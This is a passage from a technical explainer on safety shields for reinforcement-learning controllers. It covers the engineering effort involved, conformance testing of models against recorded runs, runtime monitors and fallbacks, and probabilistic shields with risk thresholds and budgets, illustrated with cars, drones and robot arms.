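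| Task | When the engineer has to do it again |
|---|---|
| Write the software that solves the game | Rarely, since general tools exist |
| Choose the state variables and define the accident | For a new kind of situation, such as a roundabout |
| Set the limits on the car's own brakes and throttle | For a new vehicle, or for different tyres or loads |
| Set the limits on delay and sensor error | For a new sensor or a slower computer |
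| Translate sensor readings into states | For a new sensor or a new grid |
| List what other drivers can do | For a new site or different traffic rules |
| Set the limits on pedestrians | For a new site or a different group of users |
| Choose the grid and the time step | After many of the changes above |
| Solve the game, run tests and adjust | After every change |

The settings depend on one another, so a small change can cause a lot of work. Suppose a new version of the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 2. Half a second of braking now reduces its speed by 1.5 m/s, which is no longer a whole number of 1 m/s intervals. The engineer could halve the intervals, which would almost quadruple the number of states, or shorten the time step to a third of a second. The shorter step would change how far a pedestrian can move in one step and turn a delay of 1.5 seconds into four and a half steps, which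 the engineer would have to round up to five.

Different groups of pedestrians also need different settings, so a site next to a school would need different numbers from one next to a retirement home. In his later work on the car park, Cano Córdoba uses a probabilistic model in which the typical spread of a pedestrian's speed in each direction is 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. He found the model's grid, with intervals of 2 metres and 2 m/s, after "some trial and error".

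The function that translates sensor readings into states is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the game. If the model has a cell from 10 to 12 metres and the function rounds 11.2 metres up to 12, the shield looks up the wrong cell. The proof depends on the function and the model dividing the road in the same way.

### What software can take over

Recent tools have reduced some of this work. Pranger and Könighofer's library connects the shield to the learning software, but users usually still have to write the model in a specialised language that many reinforcement learning practitioners do not know.

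Brorholt and colleagues automated a different part, the sampling of possible outcomes, which they had designed by hand for each model in their earlier work. The new tool draws the outcomes from the simulator, so the user no longer has to identify every source of randomness. The user still sets the cell size, the grid limits and the number of samples, and decides which variables to leave out. Unlike the hand-designed sampling, which covered the random outcomes systematically, the new tool may miss rare ones.

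Gleirscher divides the work of building the safety controller for the factory work cell in the previous section into 12 steps, nine of which come before software can generate anything. The engineer models the process, splits it into activities, lists the hazards of each activity, assigns risks, estimates how often people and sensors fail, designs responses to each hazard, including alternatives, and estimates the costs of each action. Software then combines the parts, selects a controller and checks it.

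The work in some of these steps grows quickly with the size of the application. Gleirscher asks the engineer to compare the risk of each pair of activities, because people often cannot state how risky one activity is in absolute terms. His example has four activities, which require six comparisons, and six safety modes (such as normal operation or an emergency stop), which require 15. A tenth activity would require nine new comparisons. The engineer also has to know the process model well to connect the hazards to it correctly.

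Engineers had similar experiences with supervisory control, the older theory related to shielding. *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) describes a method that computes a controller from a model of the machine and a model of the requirements, and applies it to a printing process. Engineers first have to simplify the machine's continuous motion into discrete events. If the controller fails validation, they revise the machine model, the requirements or both. Software engineers using this framework spend less time writing code and more time writing models. The work also included translating the specification into another modelling language, because the chosen tool did not accept the original.

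### How much time it takes

No published study appears to have measured how many hours engineers spend fitting a shield. Cano Córdoba calls the repeated tuning labour-intensive, and Pranger and Könighofer mention "substantial engineering effort", but neither gives a figure. Gleirscher lists the steps but not how long they took. It is therefore unclear whether adapting a shield to a second vehicle takes hours or months.

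The closest measurement concerns a small part of a related task. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) compares people with a language model at repairing syntax errors, which break the rules of the modelling language. On eight models, people took an average of 268 seconds per model, ranging from 145 to 375. The automated method took 77 seconds and about four attempts. It cost 7 cents per model, compared with $1.48 for a programmer paid $20 an hour.

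These figures are a poor guide to the total effort, because syntax errors are the easiest kind to notice. A tool rejects a model with a missing bracket and can usually locate the error. If an engineer enters a car's maximum braking as 2 m/s² when it is actually 8 m/s², the model is still syntactically valid, the game has a solution, and the tool produces a shield without any warning.

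## How can one tell whether the model is conservative enough?

The software gives no warning when a limit is wrong, so engineers have to compare the model with the real system. They check for conformance, which means that the model includes every behavior of the real system that matters for safety.

Test drives without a collision do not establish conformance, because they may never have included the behaviour that the model omits. Suppose the crossing model assumes that the other car brakes at no more than 2 m/s², and every driver in the tests stays within that limit. All the tests succeed, but the first driver who brakes harder in the middle of the crossing may cause a crash.

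Behaviour that the model omits leads to a collision only when the car is in a vulnerable state and the agent picks the wrong action. Suppose that one in 1,000 half-second steps contains a move the model excludes, and that one in 500 of these moves ends in a collision. An engineer who compares every step with the model will see about seven departures from it an hour, but only about one collision every 69 hours.

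This comparison should use the raw readings, because rounding to the grid can hide a departure, as it did when the other car at the crossing braked slightly too hard. In his simulations, Cano Córdoba saw states without an allowed action. These also reveal departures, but only those that have already taken the car out of the winning region.

### Fitting the bounds to recorded runs

The best-developed test is called reachset conformance. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, credit Althoff and Dolan with introducing it in 2012 and Roehm and colleagues with formalising it in 2016. A reachable set contains every output that the model can produce at a given time, from a given starting state and with given commands. The test works as follows:

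1. Record runs of the real system, including the starting state, the commands and the measurements.
2. For each run, compute the model's reachable set at each time, using the same starting state and commands.
3. Check that every measurement lies inside the set for its time.
4. If a measurement lies outside, enlarge the bounds on the model's disturbances until it fits, while keeping the sets as small as possible.
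5. Repeat the check on new runs that played no part in the fitting.

For example, suppose a delivery robot is commanded to drive at 1 m/s. In the model, its actual speed may differ from the command by up to w, so after t seconds it has travelled between (1 − w) · t and (1 + w) · t metres. The engineer starts with w = 0.05 m/s and records one run.

| Time | Measured position | Reachable set for w = 0.05 | Inside? | Bound needed for this step alone |
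|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.52 m | 0.475 to 0.525 m | yes | 0.04 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.06 m | 0.95 to 1.05 m | no | 0.08 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1.55 m | 1.425 to 1.575 m | yes | 0.02 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 2.07 m | 1.90 to 2.10 m | yes | 0.04 m/s |

The second measurement is 1 cm outside its set. Raising w to 0.06 brings all four measurements inside, so the model passes the test for this run.

A shield needs a larger bound, because at every step it reads the robot's current state and uses the model to predict the next one. When the robot is at 0.52 m, the model with w = 0.06 predicts a position between 0.99 and 1.05 m half a second later, but the robot reaches 1.06 m. It covers 0.54 m in that step, an average of 1.08 m/s, so the shield needs w = 0.08. The last column of the table shows this calculation for each step.

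*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) calls the stricter requirement simulation conformance. It requires measurements of the full state, and the model must reproduce every measured step. Trace conformance is between the two in strictness and requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole sequence of outputs.

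A model can pass the reachset test even if it excludes every real run. Suppose the wind blows a drone 1 metre east or west of its course and holds it there, but in the model the drone always swings to the opposite side one step later. In both reality and the model, the drone may be on either side at each time step, so the reachable sets match. But after the drone has drifted east, a shield using this model would rule out its being in the east at the next step, even though it will still be there.

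In simulations of a pendulum and a small quadrotor, the models that Lützow and colleagues fitted for reachset conformance did not reproduce any new run in full. The models fitted for simulation conformance reproduced 98% to 99% of new runs, including their states, but for the quadrotor, these models' reachable sets were about two-thirds wider than those of the reachset-conformant models.

Computing the reachable sets can also introduce errors. Most machines have nonlinear dynamics, for which software can usually only approximate the sets. If it overestimates a set, a measurement may lie inside the estimate but outside the true set, so the check passes when it should fail. Lützow and colleagues use a linear approximation of the dynamics and add the largest possible approximation error to the model's disturbances. Without this correction, the simulation-conformant model could reproduce about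 90% of new quadrotor runs, falling to 70% as the disturbances grew. With it, the model could reproduce about 96%, but the sets were 7% to 30% larger.

### How one outlier changes the bound

Suppose the engineer records 200 runs of the delivery robot, and the speed error stays within 0.08 m/s in all but one. In that run, the robot rolls down a short ramp and briefly drives 0.40 m/s too fast. To cover this run, the bound has to rise to 0.40 m/s, and it then applies to every step of every later run. If the shield predicts two seconds ahead, the higher bound increases the uncertainty in the robot's position from ±0.16 to ±0.80 metres. The robot then has to keep an extra 0.64 metres from obstacles in its path, even on level floors.

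The engineer could delete the outlier, which is reasonable if a second sensor shows that the reading was false. But if the robot really did drive that fast, deleting it would make the model exclude something the robot has already done. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, mention earlier robot-arm research that excluded distant outliers and a proposal to use outliers to detect faults.

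A better solution is to use one bound for ramps and another for level floors. The shield then needs the locations of the ramps, and the engineer needs enough recordings from each surface.

### Tests on real robots

Liu and colleagues fitted disturbance bounds to a six-joint Schunk robot arm. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movements with random targets, speeds and accelerations, taking a measurement every 4 milliseconds. They treated each measurement as the start of a test case, which gave 497,880 test cases for each joint.

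Of the six models compared, the simplest described only the motion of the joint. The most detailed also included the delay in sending commands and receiving measurements, and the software that estimates the joint's speed. For the first joint, the simplest model needed a bound of 2.20 rad/s² on unexplained acceleration, and the most detailed needed 0.76. Depending on the joint, the most detailed model's reachable sets were 10 to 16 times smaller by the measure minimised in fitting. Much of what looked like random disturbance was therefore predictable behaviour that the simplest model left out.

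Since the fitting procedure enlarges the bounds until every measurement fits, all six models conformed to the recorded data. Liu and colleagues then used each model to design a new controller for the arm, ran it and checked the new measurements. The models without the delay proved unsuitable because their controllers reacted so strongly that the real arm became unstable, and covering the new measurements would have required disturbances too large for any acceptable controller.

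The new measurements conformed to the most detailed model for all six joints. A model that included the delay but not the speed estimation had to be fitted again for two joints. For one of them, the bound on unexplained acceleration rose by 40%, from 4.71 to 6.59 rad/s².

The original recordings came from a hand-tuned controller that had not triggered the behaviour missing from the simpler models. A shield also changes the situations the system encounters, so the engineer has to repeat the conformance check with the shield running. Some behaviour is hard to test because, as Liu and colleagues note, deliberately making an arm unstable could endanger the hardware and its operator.

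Lützow and colleagues tested their method on recordings of a KUKA industrial robot. They fitted the bounds to 200 windows of about half a second each. The trace-conformant model reproduced about 98% of new windows on average, slightly more than the 97% their theory guarantees.

A rate of 98% is low for a shield, because about one window in 50 contains something the model excludes, or roughly one departure every 25 seconds. The new windows also came from the same 34 recorded trajectories as the old ones, so the result does not show how well the model covers a different task. Because Lützow and colleagues smoothed the measurements first, their guarantee applies to the smoothed signals, which may not show a brief jolt.

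### What finite data can show

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. But they can limit how often the real system is likely to leave the model.

Suppose the engineer fixes the model and then records n independent drives, none of which leaves it. If p is the true chance that a drive leaves the model, the chance of seeing no departure in n drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

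(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The upper bound is 1% after 300 drives without a departure, and 0.01% after 30,000. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of successful drives can establish an absolute guarantee. The same formula applies if the engineer counts collisions instead.

The calculation changes if the engineer uses the same drives to fit the bounds. Lützow and colleagues prove a limit for this case that depends on d, the number of bounds fitted. Let ε be the acceptable chance that a new run leaves the model. The confidence that the true chance is no higher than ε is at least:

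1 − Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to d − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. If the engineer fits only one bound, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives 3/n again. With more bounds, the model can fit the recorded runs more closely, so the same number of runs is weaker evidence about new ones.

| Bounds fitted | 95% upper limit on the chance of leaving the model | Runs needed for a limit of 1% |
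|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3/n | about 300 |
| 5 | about 9/n | about 900 |
| 7 | about 12/n | about 1,200 |
| 13 | about 19/n | about 1,900 |

Giving a delivery robot separate bounds for ramps and level floors makes the shield less cautious, but it requires more data for the same confidence.

Both calculations require independent runs. The 497,880 test cases from the Schunk arm are not independent, because neighbouring cases share almost all of their data. Treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.0006%. If a typical movement lasted ten seconds and only whole movements were independent, the recording would contain 200 independent runs, and the limit for a single bound would be 1.5%.

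The runs must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers can look for omissions more directly by staging difficult situations, such as another car braking hard in the middle of the crossing. These tests may expose a wrong limit quickly, but they do not show how often the model fails in ordinary traffic, because they are not a random sample of it.

### Detecting departures during operation

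No matter how thorough the tests are, the real system may do something the model excludes. Cano Córdoba's shields have no defined response to this, and any response would require the system to first detect that it has happened.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer that derives a runtime monitor from a model that has been proved safe. The monitor checks whether the model allows the transition between two successive states of the real system. ModelPlex monitors the behaviour of the environment as well as the decisions of an unverified controller, while an older design, Simplex, monitors only the controller's decisions. ModelPlex monitors also come with a proof of correctness. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part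 of the state.

For the delivery robot with a command of 1 m/s and a bound of 0.08 m/s, the monitor would check that each half-second movement is between 0.46 and 0.54 metres. If the robot moved 0.60 metres, the monitor would raise an alarm. In a safety game, the monitor only has to look up whether any environment move leads from the old state and action to the new state.

If the system starts in the winning region and every step passes the monitor's check, the shield's proof has applied to the whole run so far. The monitor can raise an alarm only after an unexpected step happens, so it does not help if that step was the collision. It also misses faults that look normal, such as the water gauge that freezes at a plausible level. The monitor is practical only if the real system seldom takes a step the model rules out, and one based on the KUKA model would raise an alarm about every 25 seconds.

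### Falling back to a safe action

After an alarm, the system can brake, land or switch to another prepared manoeuvre. The absolute guarantee remains valid only if the manoeuvre is safe from the system's current state, under assumptions that still hold.

The cause of the alarm may also affect the fallback. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 m/s and can normally brake at 1 m/s², and so stops within half a metre. If a wet floor caused the alarm and reduces braking to 0.25 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres. The engineer therefore has to compute the fallback with worse limits than those for normal operation.

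The robot must also have kept those 2 metres free before the alarm, which makes the shield more cautious all the time. If the fallback has to work after every physically possible departure from the model, the shield can't be any less cautious than if it had allowed for all of them from the start, as with the shield that relies on traffic rules until someone breaks one. Engineers can make the shield less cautious by covering only some departures, such as wet floors but not broken brakes, but the guarantee then covers only those.

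### Choosing the least risky action

An unexpected step may leave the system in a state outside the winning region, where every action could lead to a violation but some actions are still much better than others.

Suppose a southward gust, which the model excludes, pushes the drone from 1B to 1A on its map, where the shield allows no action. If the drone flies north, it returns to the winning region in calm air and crashes only if two eastward gusts come in a row. If it flies east, it reaches 2A in any weather, and one eastward gust can then crash it. If an eastward gust has a 5% chance at each step and the drone always turns north from 2A, the chance of a crash is 1 in 400 when it first flies north and 1 in 20 when it first flies east.

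A shield that stores these probabilities, as Pranger and Könighofer's library does, can choose to fly north. An engineer without reliable probabilities could instead rank the actions by the number of gusts needed to cause a crash, which is two for north and one for east.

Neither method restores the absolute guarantee. The calculated risk is also only as accurate as the model, which the southward gust has just shown to be wrong. If such gusts can happen again, both routes are more dangerous than calculated.

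### Recomputing the shield

Regaining an absolute guarantee for behaviour the model excluded requires adding that behaviour to the model and solving the game again. The new guarantee applies if the current state is in the new winning region and the wider model covers everything that happens afterwards. If the wider model has no winning region, as on the drone's map with southward gusts, the drone has to land.

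Recomputing the shield may also take too long. Even the fastest of Cano Córdoba's shields for the crossing took longer to compute than the half second between the car's decisions, so a fallback has to keep the car safe until the new shield is ready. Alternatively, the engineer can compute several shields in advance and let the system switch to a more cautious one after an alarm. For the delivery robot, these could be shields with speed bounds of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40 m/s.

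It is hard to know how much wider the new bounds should be. According to the theory of Lützow and colleagues, if conditions have not changed, the average chance that a new run's error exceeds the largest error in n earlier runs is at most 1/(n + 1). After 200 runs, this limit is about 0.5%, so a single departure may be bad luck, and a slightly wider bound may be enough. Several departures in a row suggest a change, such as a worn tyre or a new type of floor, that makes the old recordings a poor guide.

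When a design changes in a known way, such as using a part from a different supplier, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend widening the bounds at once and then refitting them to new measurements. Until there are enough new measurements, the engineer has to judge how wide the bounds should be.

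## Do probabilistic models remove the problem?

After his experiments in CARLA, Cano Córdoba built a second set of shields for a simulated car park, this time with a probabilistic model. Such a model can include unlikely events without requiring the shield to prevent every accident they might cause. The shield intervenes only when the chance of an accident becomes too high. The engineer no longer has to treat rare events as impossible, but has to supply their probabilities. The shield also no longer guarantees that accidents will never happen.

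### How a probabilistic shield measures risk

For each state of an MDP, the shield needs the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps. The number h is the horizon, and "minimal" means that the agent acts as safely as it can throughout. If x_h(s) stands for this probability, then:

- x_h(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- x₀(s) = 0 if s is not unsafe
- x_h(s) = the minimum over all actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′) otherwise

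The computation starts with a horizon of zero steps and extends it one step at a time. The risk of an action is the sum in the last line for that action. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

On the drone's six-cell map, with a 5% chance of an eastward gust at each step, the risk of a crash is zero in the northern row. It is 5% in 2A, where one gust can cause a crash, and 0.25% in 1A, where a crash takes two gusts in a row. A horizon longer than three steps does not change any of these figures.

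In many systems, the horizon has to be finite because the long-run probability of a violation is one. Jansen and colleagues also note that errors in the model accumulate as the horizon grows. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

A shield with a short horizon can detect a danger too late to avoid it. Jansen and colleagues tested a ten-step horizon in Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding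 the player.

### How much risk to allow

Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute threshold, ε. Their shield allows an action if its risk is at most ε. With a threshold of 3%, the drone may turn south at 1B but not at 2B.

An absolute threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action. In 2A, even the safest action has a risk of 5%. The drone can end up there while obeying the shield, since it may turn south at 1B and a gust may then blow it from 1A to 2A. The shield has to fall back on the safest action in that case.

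A relative threshold avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues compare the risks, and allow an action a if:

δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk

Cano Córdoba compares the chances of staying safe, and allows it if:

1 − risk(a) ≥ λ · (1 − lowest risk)

The two rules look similar but can give very different results. The table applies them to the drone with δ = λ = 0.9.

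| Drone in | Picks | Risk | Absolute, ε = 3% | Relative risk, δ = 0.9 | Relative safety, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | south | 0.24% | yes | no | yes |
| 2B | south | 4.75% | no | no | yes |
| 1A | north | 0.25% | yes | yes | yes |
| 1A | east | 5% | no | no | yes |
| 2A | north | 5% | no | yes | yes |
| 2A | west | 5.24% | no | yes | yes |

At 1B and 2B, the drone also has an action with no risk. Jansen and colleagues' rule then blocks every action with a positive risk, so in the winning region it is as strict as a worst-case shield, up to the horizon. Cano Córdoba's rule allows a risk of up to 10% in the same cells. An engineer who copied a threshold of 0.9 from one publication to the other would get a much more permissive or much stricter shield.

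### When allowed risks add up

Each of these rules evaluates one decision at a time and assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may not.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task in which the chance of a violation must not exceed 10%. At each step, the agent chooses between action A and a riskier action B, and it meets the requirement if it takes B at most once. Suppose B causes a violation 8% of the time and A never does. At the first step, the shield allows B because the agent could choose A from then on and keep the total risk at 8%. At each later step, the shield does not count the risk the agent has already taken, so it allows B again. An agent that takes B at every step has a total risk of 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

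The shield could forbid B, but in other models the same rule can block every action even though a safe policy exists. It could also remember the first B and block the second. Könighofer and colleagues consider this conservative and hard to compute, and note that it restricts the agent because of risks that have already passed without harm. They therefore choose the shield that allows B every time, and acknowledge that an agent using it may break the 10% limit.

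The total risk can even reach 100%. In an example from Cano Córdoba, an agent chooses between two actions. The first causes an accident 10% of the time and otherwise leads back to the same choice. The second causes an accident 1% of the time and otherwise leads to permanent safety. An agent that takes the first action once and then the second has an 89.1% chance of staying safe. This is exactly 90% of the 99% chance it would have had by taking the second action immediately, so a shield with λ = 0.9 allows the first action. The shield allows this action every time the agent faces the choice, and an agent that keeps taking it will eventually have an accident with probability one.

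Jansen and colleagues also acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They describe a stricter shield that assumes the worst possible choices after the current one, but warn that it may leave the agent with no allowed actions.

### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a risk budget to the state. The agent starts with a budget equal to the total risk it may take. Whenever it acts, it also assigns a budget to each state that might come next, under two conditions:

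1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
2. No state may receive a budget below its minimal risk, so an unsafe state always receives 100%.

If q is the current budget, α(s′) the budget for the next state s′, and β(s′) an upper bound on that state's minimal risk over an unlimited horizon, the conditions are:

Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, and α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

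The budget is then always at least as large as the true risk. This holds when no steps remain, because an unsafe state has a budget of 100% and any other state has no risk. Now suppose it holds for n steps. The risk over n + 1 steps is the weighted average of the next states' risks over n steps. Each of those risks is at most its state's budget, and the average of the budgets is at most q, so this risk is also at most q. By induction, the total risk never exceeds the initial budget, however long the run lasts.

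In the four-step task, the agent starts with a risk budget of 10%. If it takes B, the 8% risk of a violation uses up 8 percentage points. The remaining 2 points cover the 92% of cases without a violation, so the new budget is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%, which is too small to take B again with certainty. The method also lets the agent randomise, as long as the average risk stays within the budget. It could therefore take B with a probability of 27% and A otherwise, for a total risk of 10%.

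The upper bound β matters because the recursion approaches the risk over an unlimited horizon from below. Stopping early would underestimate the risk, and the proof would fail. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that provides an upper bound.

They tested the method in several grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The allowed total risk ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agent stayed within it throughout training. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent in most tests, and much more slowly when the direct route to the goal was too risky. The budget also makes the learning problem larger, because the same physical state can occur with many different budgets.

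This guarantee requires a known model of everything that affects safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the budget without such a model, using estimates that the agent learns during training. Its guarantee limits only the average cost of a run, and weakens as the estimates become less accurate.

### A drone in gusty wind

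Könighofer and colleagues tested three absolute thresholds with their delivery drone. Each cell of the map had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone in that direction. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5%.

With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building, which was the longest route and earned a lower final reward. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the drone flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. These two agents learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one that could take no risk. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training.

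The threshold of zero acts as the worst-case shield here, so the detour directly measures how much longer worst-case shielding can make a route. The comparison favours the other two shields in one respect, because they were computed from the same wind probabilities used in the simulation. It does not measure how much safety they would lose if the real wind were stronger. The 3% and 5% limits apply to each decision separately, so they do not limit the risk of a whole flight.

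### Modelling a car from its digital twin

Cano Córdoba's car-park study was part of FOCETA, a European research project. A controller trained with reinforcement learning drove a car along a planned path in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. The shield could override the throttle and the brake but not the steering. Its model had one part for the car and one for a pedestrian, and assumed that neither reacted to the other.

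For the car, he used a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real vehicle called the Simrod. He could set its speed and pedals and observe the result, but could not see its equations. He built the model in four steps:

1. He chose 11 speeds from 0 to 10 m/s and seven pedal settings from −0.75 (braking) to 0.75 (accelerating).
2. For each of the 77 combinations, he drew 100 random speeds and pedal settings close to it and ran the twin for one time step with each. This makes 7,700 runs.
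3. He rounded each change in speed to the grid and used the share of runs with each result as its probability.
4. He assumed that the distance travelled is proportional to the speed, and fitted one factor for each combination.

For example, if 30 of the 100 runs round to a drop of 2 m/s and the other 70 round to no change, the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 30% and 70%. The modelled car then slows by 0.6 m/s on average, which may be close to how much the real car slows. A worst-case model would have to allow for no change at every step, so its car might never slow down.

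Probabilities don't remove every rounding error. If braking slowed the car by 0.9 m/s in all 100 runs, every change in speed would round to zero on a grid of 2 m/s, and braking would have no effect in the model. The model also keeps only one rounded value for the distance travelled, so that distance has no spread. An outcome that occurs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, in which case the model treats it as impossible.

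Cano Córdoba checked his assumptions by measuring correlations, and found that the pedal setting was closely correlated with the change in speed, and the speed with the distance travelled. These results support the model's general form, but they do not show how well the rounded version predicts the car's movements over several steps.

### Modelling pedestrians with a bell curve

At each step, a pedestrian's velocity in each of two perpendicular directions follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. Cano Córdoba set these values without citing measurements. With these values, the average adult speed is about 2.5 m/s, faster than people usually walk. His figure of 2.8 m/s is the root-mean-square speed, which gives more weight to high speeds.

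The pedestrians in his CARLA study could never move faster than 2 m/s. In the car-park model, the chance of exceeding a speed v in a single step, before rounding to the grid, is:

exp(−v² / (2σ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation in each direction. By this formula, adults exceed the earlier limit in 61% of steps and children in 80%.

The comparison changes over longer periods, because the model draws a new direction and speed at every step. A pedestrian who moves left in one step is just as likely to move right in the next, and many of the movements therefore cancel out. The table assumes steps of half a second, as in the CARLA study, because Cano Córdoba does not state the step length for the car park. Someone who obeys the 2 m/s limit can get at most 10 metres from their starting point in five seconds.

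| Pedestrian | Faster than 2 m/s in one step | More than 10 m away after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61% | 0.7% |
| Elderly person | 14% | practically 0% |
| Child | 80% | 11% |

Over half a second, the probabilistic model allows for faster movement than the worst-case model does. Over five seconds, it assigns low probabilities to distances that the worst-case model allows, including some that people cover in everyday life. An adult walking steadily at 1.4 m/s covers 7 metres in five seconds, but the model gives an adult only a 9% chance of getting that far. An elderly person walking steadily at 1 m/s covers 5 metres, and the model gives an elderly person a 0.7% chance of getting that far.

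Cano Córdoba acknowledges that real pedestrians have inertia, but expects the effect to be limited because they move slowly. That is reasonable for a horizon of one or two steps, but with a longer horizon, the shield could underestimate the risk from someone walking straight towards the car's path. Adding the pedestrian's current velocity to the state would correct this but make the model much larger.

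When each pedestrian has a separate shield, the threshold also does not limit the combined risk. If each shield allows a 5% risk and five people are nearby, the chance of hitting at least one could be as high as 23%, assuming the risks are independent. Cano Córdoba's method has this problem because it allows any action that every shield allows. Jansen and colleagues also analyse each opponent separately, but then combine the probabilities.

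### Shield against emergency brake

Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake, which activates when the expected time to a collision becomes too short. He generated 20 configurations of pedestrians with random positions and velocities and ran each for 20 seconds with the emergency brake, with the shield, and with both. When both intervened, the emergency brake took priority. The table gives averages and standard deviations. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting.

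| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake active (% of time) | 19 ± 11 | 8 ± 8 | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 3.95 ± 0.86 | 4.07 ± 0.96 |
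| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 5.2 |

Adding the shield more than halved the time the emergency brake was active. The shield alone gave the smoothest ride, with 35% less jerk than the emergency brake alone. The shield and emergency brake together used the brake pedal most and stayed furthest from the goal, so Cano Córdoba thinks the combination may be too conservative.

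The spreads are large, and there are only 20 configurations. If we treat the runs with each system as independent samples, the difference in jerk is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The drop in emergency braking is much more convincing, at about 3.6 times its standard error. Comparing the systems within each configuration would be more precise, but the thesis reports only the overall figures.

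The study also does not report the number of collisions. Cano Córdoba says he designed the scenarios so that a collision would happen unless a safety system intervened, so this number would show how often each system succeeded. Even 20 runs without a collision would be weak evidence, since the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would still be 14%.

It is also hard to judge how much the probabilities contributed, because the study does not include a worst-case shield for the same car park. The smoother ride may come from looking several steps ahead, which a worst-case shield also does. The thesis does not give the threshold or the horizon, so readers cannot tell how much risk the shield allowed.

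### What the probabilities relax and what they require

A probabilistic shield can allow some actions where a worst-case shield allows none. On the map with southward gusts, for example, it can let the drone fly for a limited time if the risk is acceptable. The engineer can also include motor failures and large sensor errors at their estimated rates.

With a probabilistic model, however, the size of each probability matters. If the true chance of a gust on the six-cell map is 10% instead of 5%, the risk of crashing after turning south at 1B rises from 0.24% to 0.9%, almost four times as much, because a crash requires two gusts. The model must also describe how events depend on each other, as the example of pedestrians without inertia shows.

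A probabilistic model is also harder to make conservative. In a safety game, adding an outcome never makes the shield less cautious. But probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the probability of one outcome lowers that of another. At 3B, calm air lets the drone fly south into the building, while a gust holds it against the net. Overestimating the chance of a gust can be cautious in other cells, but here doubling it would lower the estimated risk of turning south from 95% to 90%.

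A probabilistic model still needs a complete list of possible outcomes. The engineer still has to choose the state variables, the grid and the time step, and now also a horizon and a threshold. In the car-park study, software could do much of the work of modelling the car, and the same 7,700 runs could be repeated for another vehicle that has a digital twin. The pedestrians have no digital twin, so Cano Córdoba had to replace one assumed top speed with three assumed distributions. Checking those distributions would require recordings of people in a car park.

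## Can fitted models be reused or learned from data?

Engineers can avoid setting some of these numbers by hand. They can prove a shield safe for a whole family of machines and leave quantities such as the braking rate unspecified until the machine runs, or they can let software estimate a model's probabilities from recorded transitions. Either way, someone still has to decide what the real system can never do.

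### One proof for many trains

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the first method with a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, an agent either brakes or accelerates. Let x be the train's position, v its speed, e the point it must not pass, A its acceleration and B its braking rate. The shield always allows braking, but it allows acceleration only if:

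x + v · T + ½ · A · T² + (v + A · T)² / (2 · B) ≤ e

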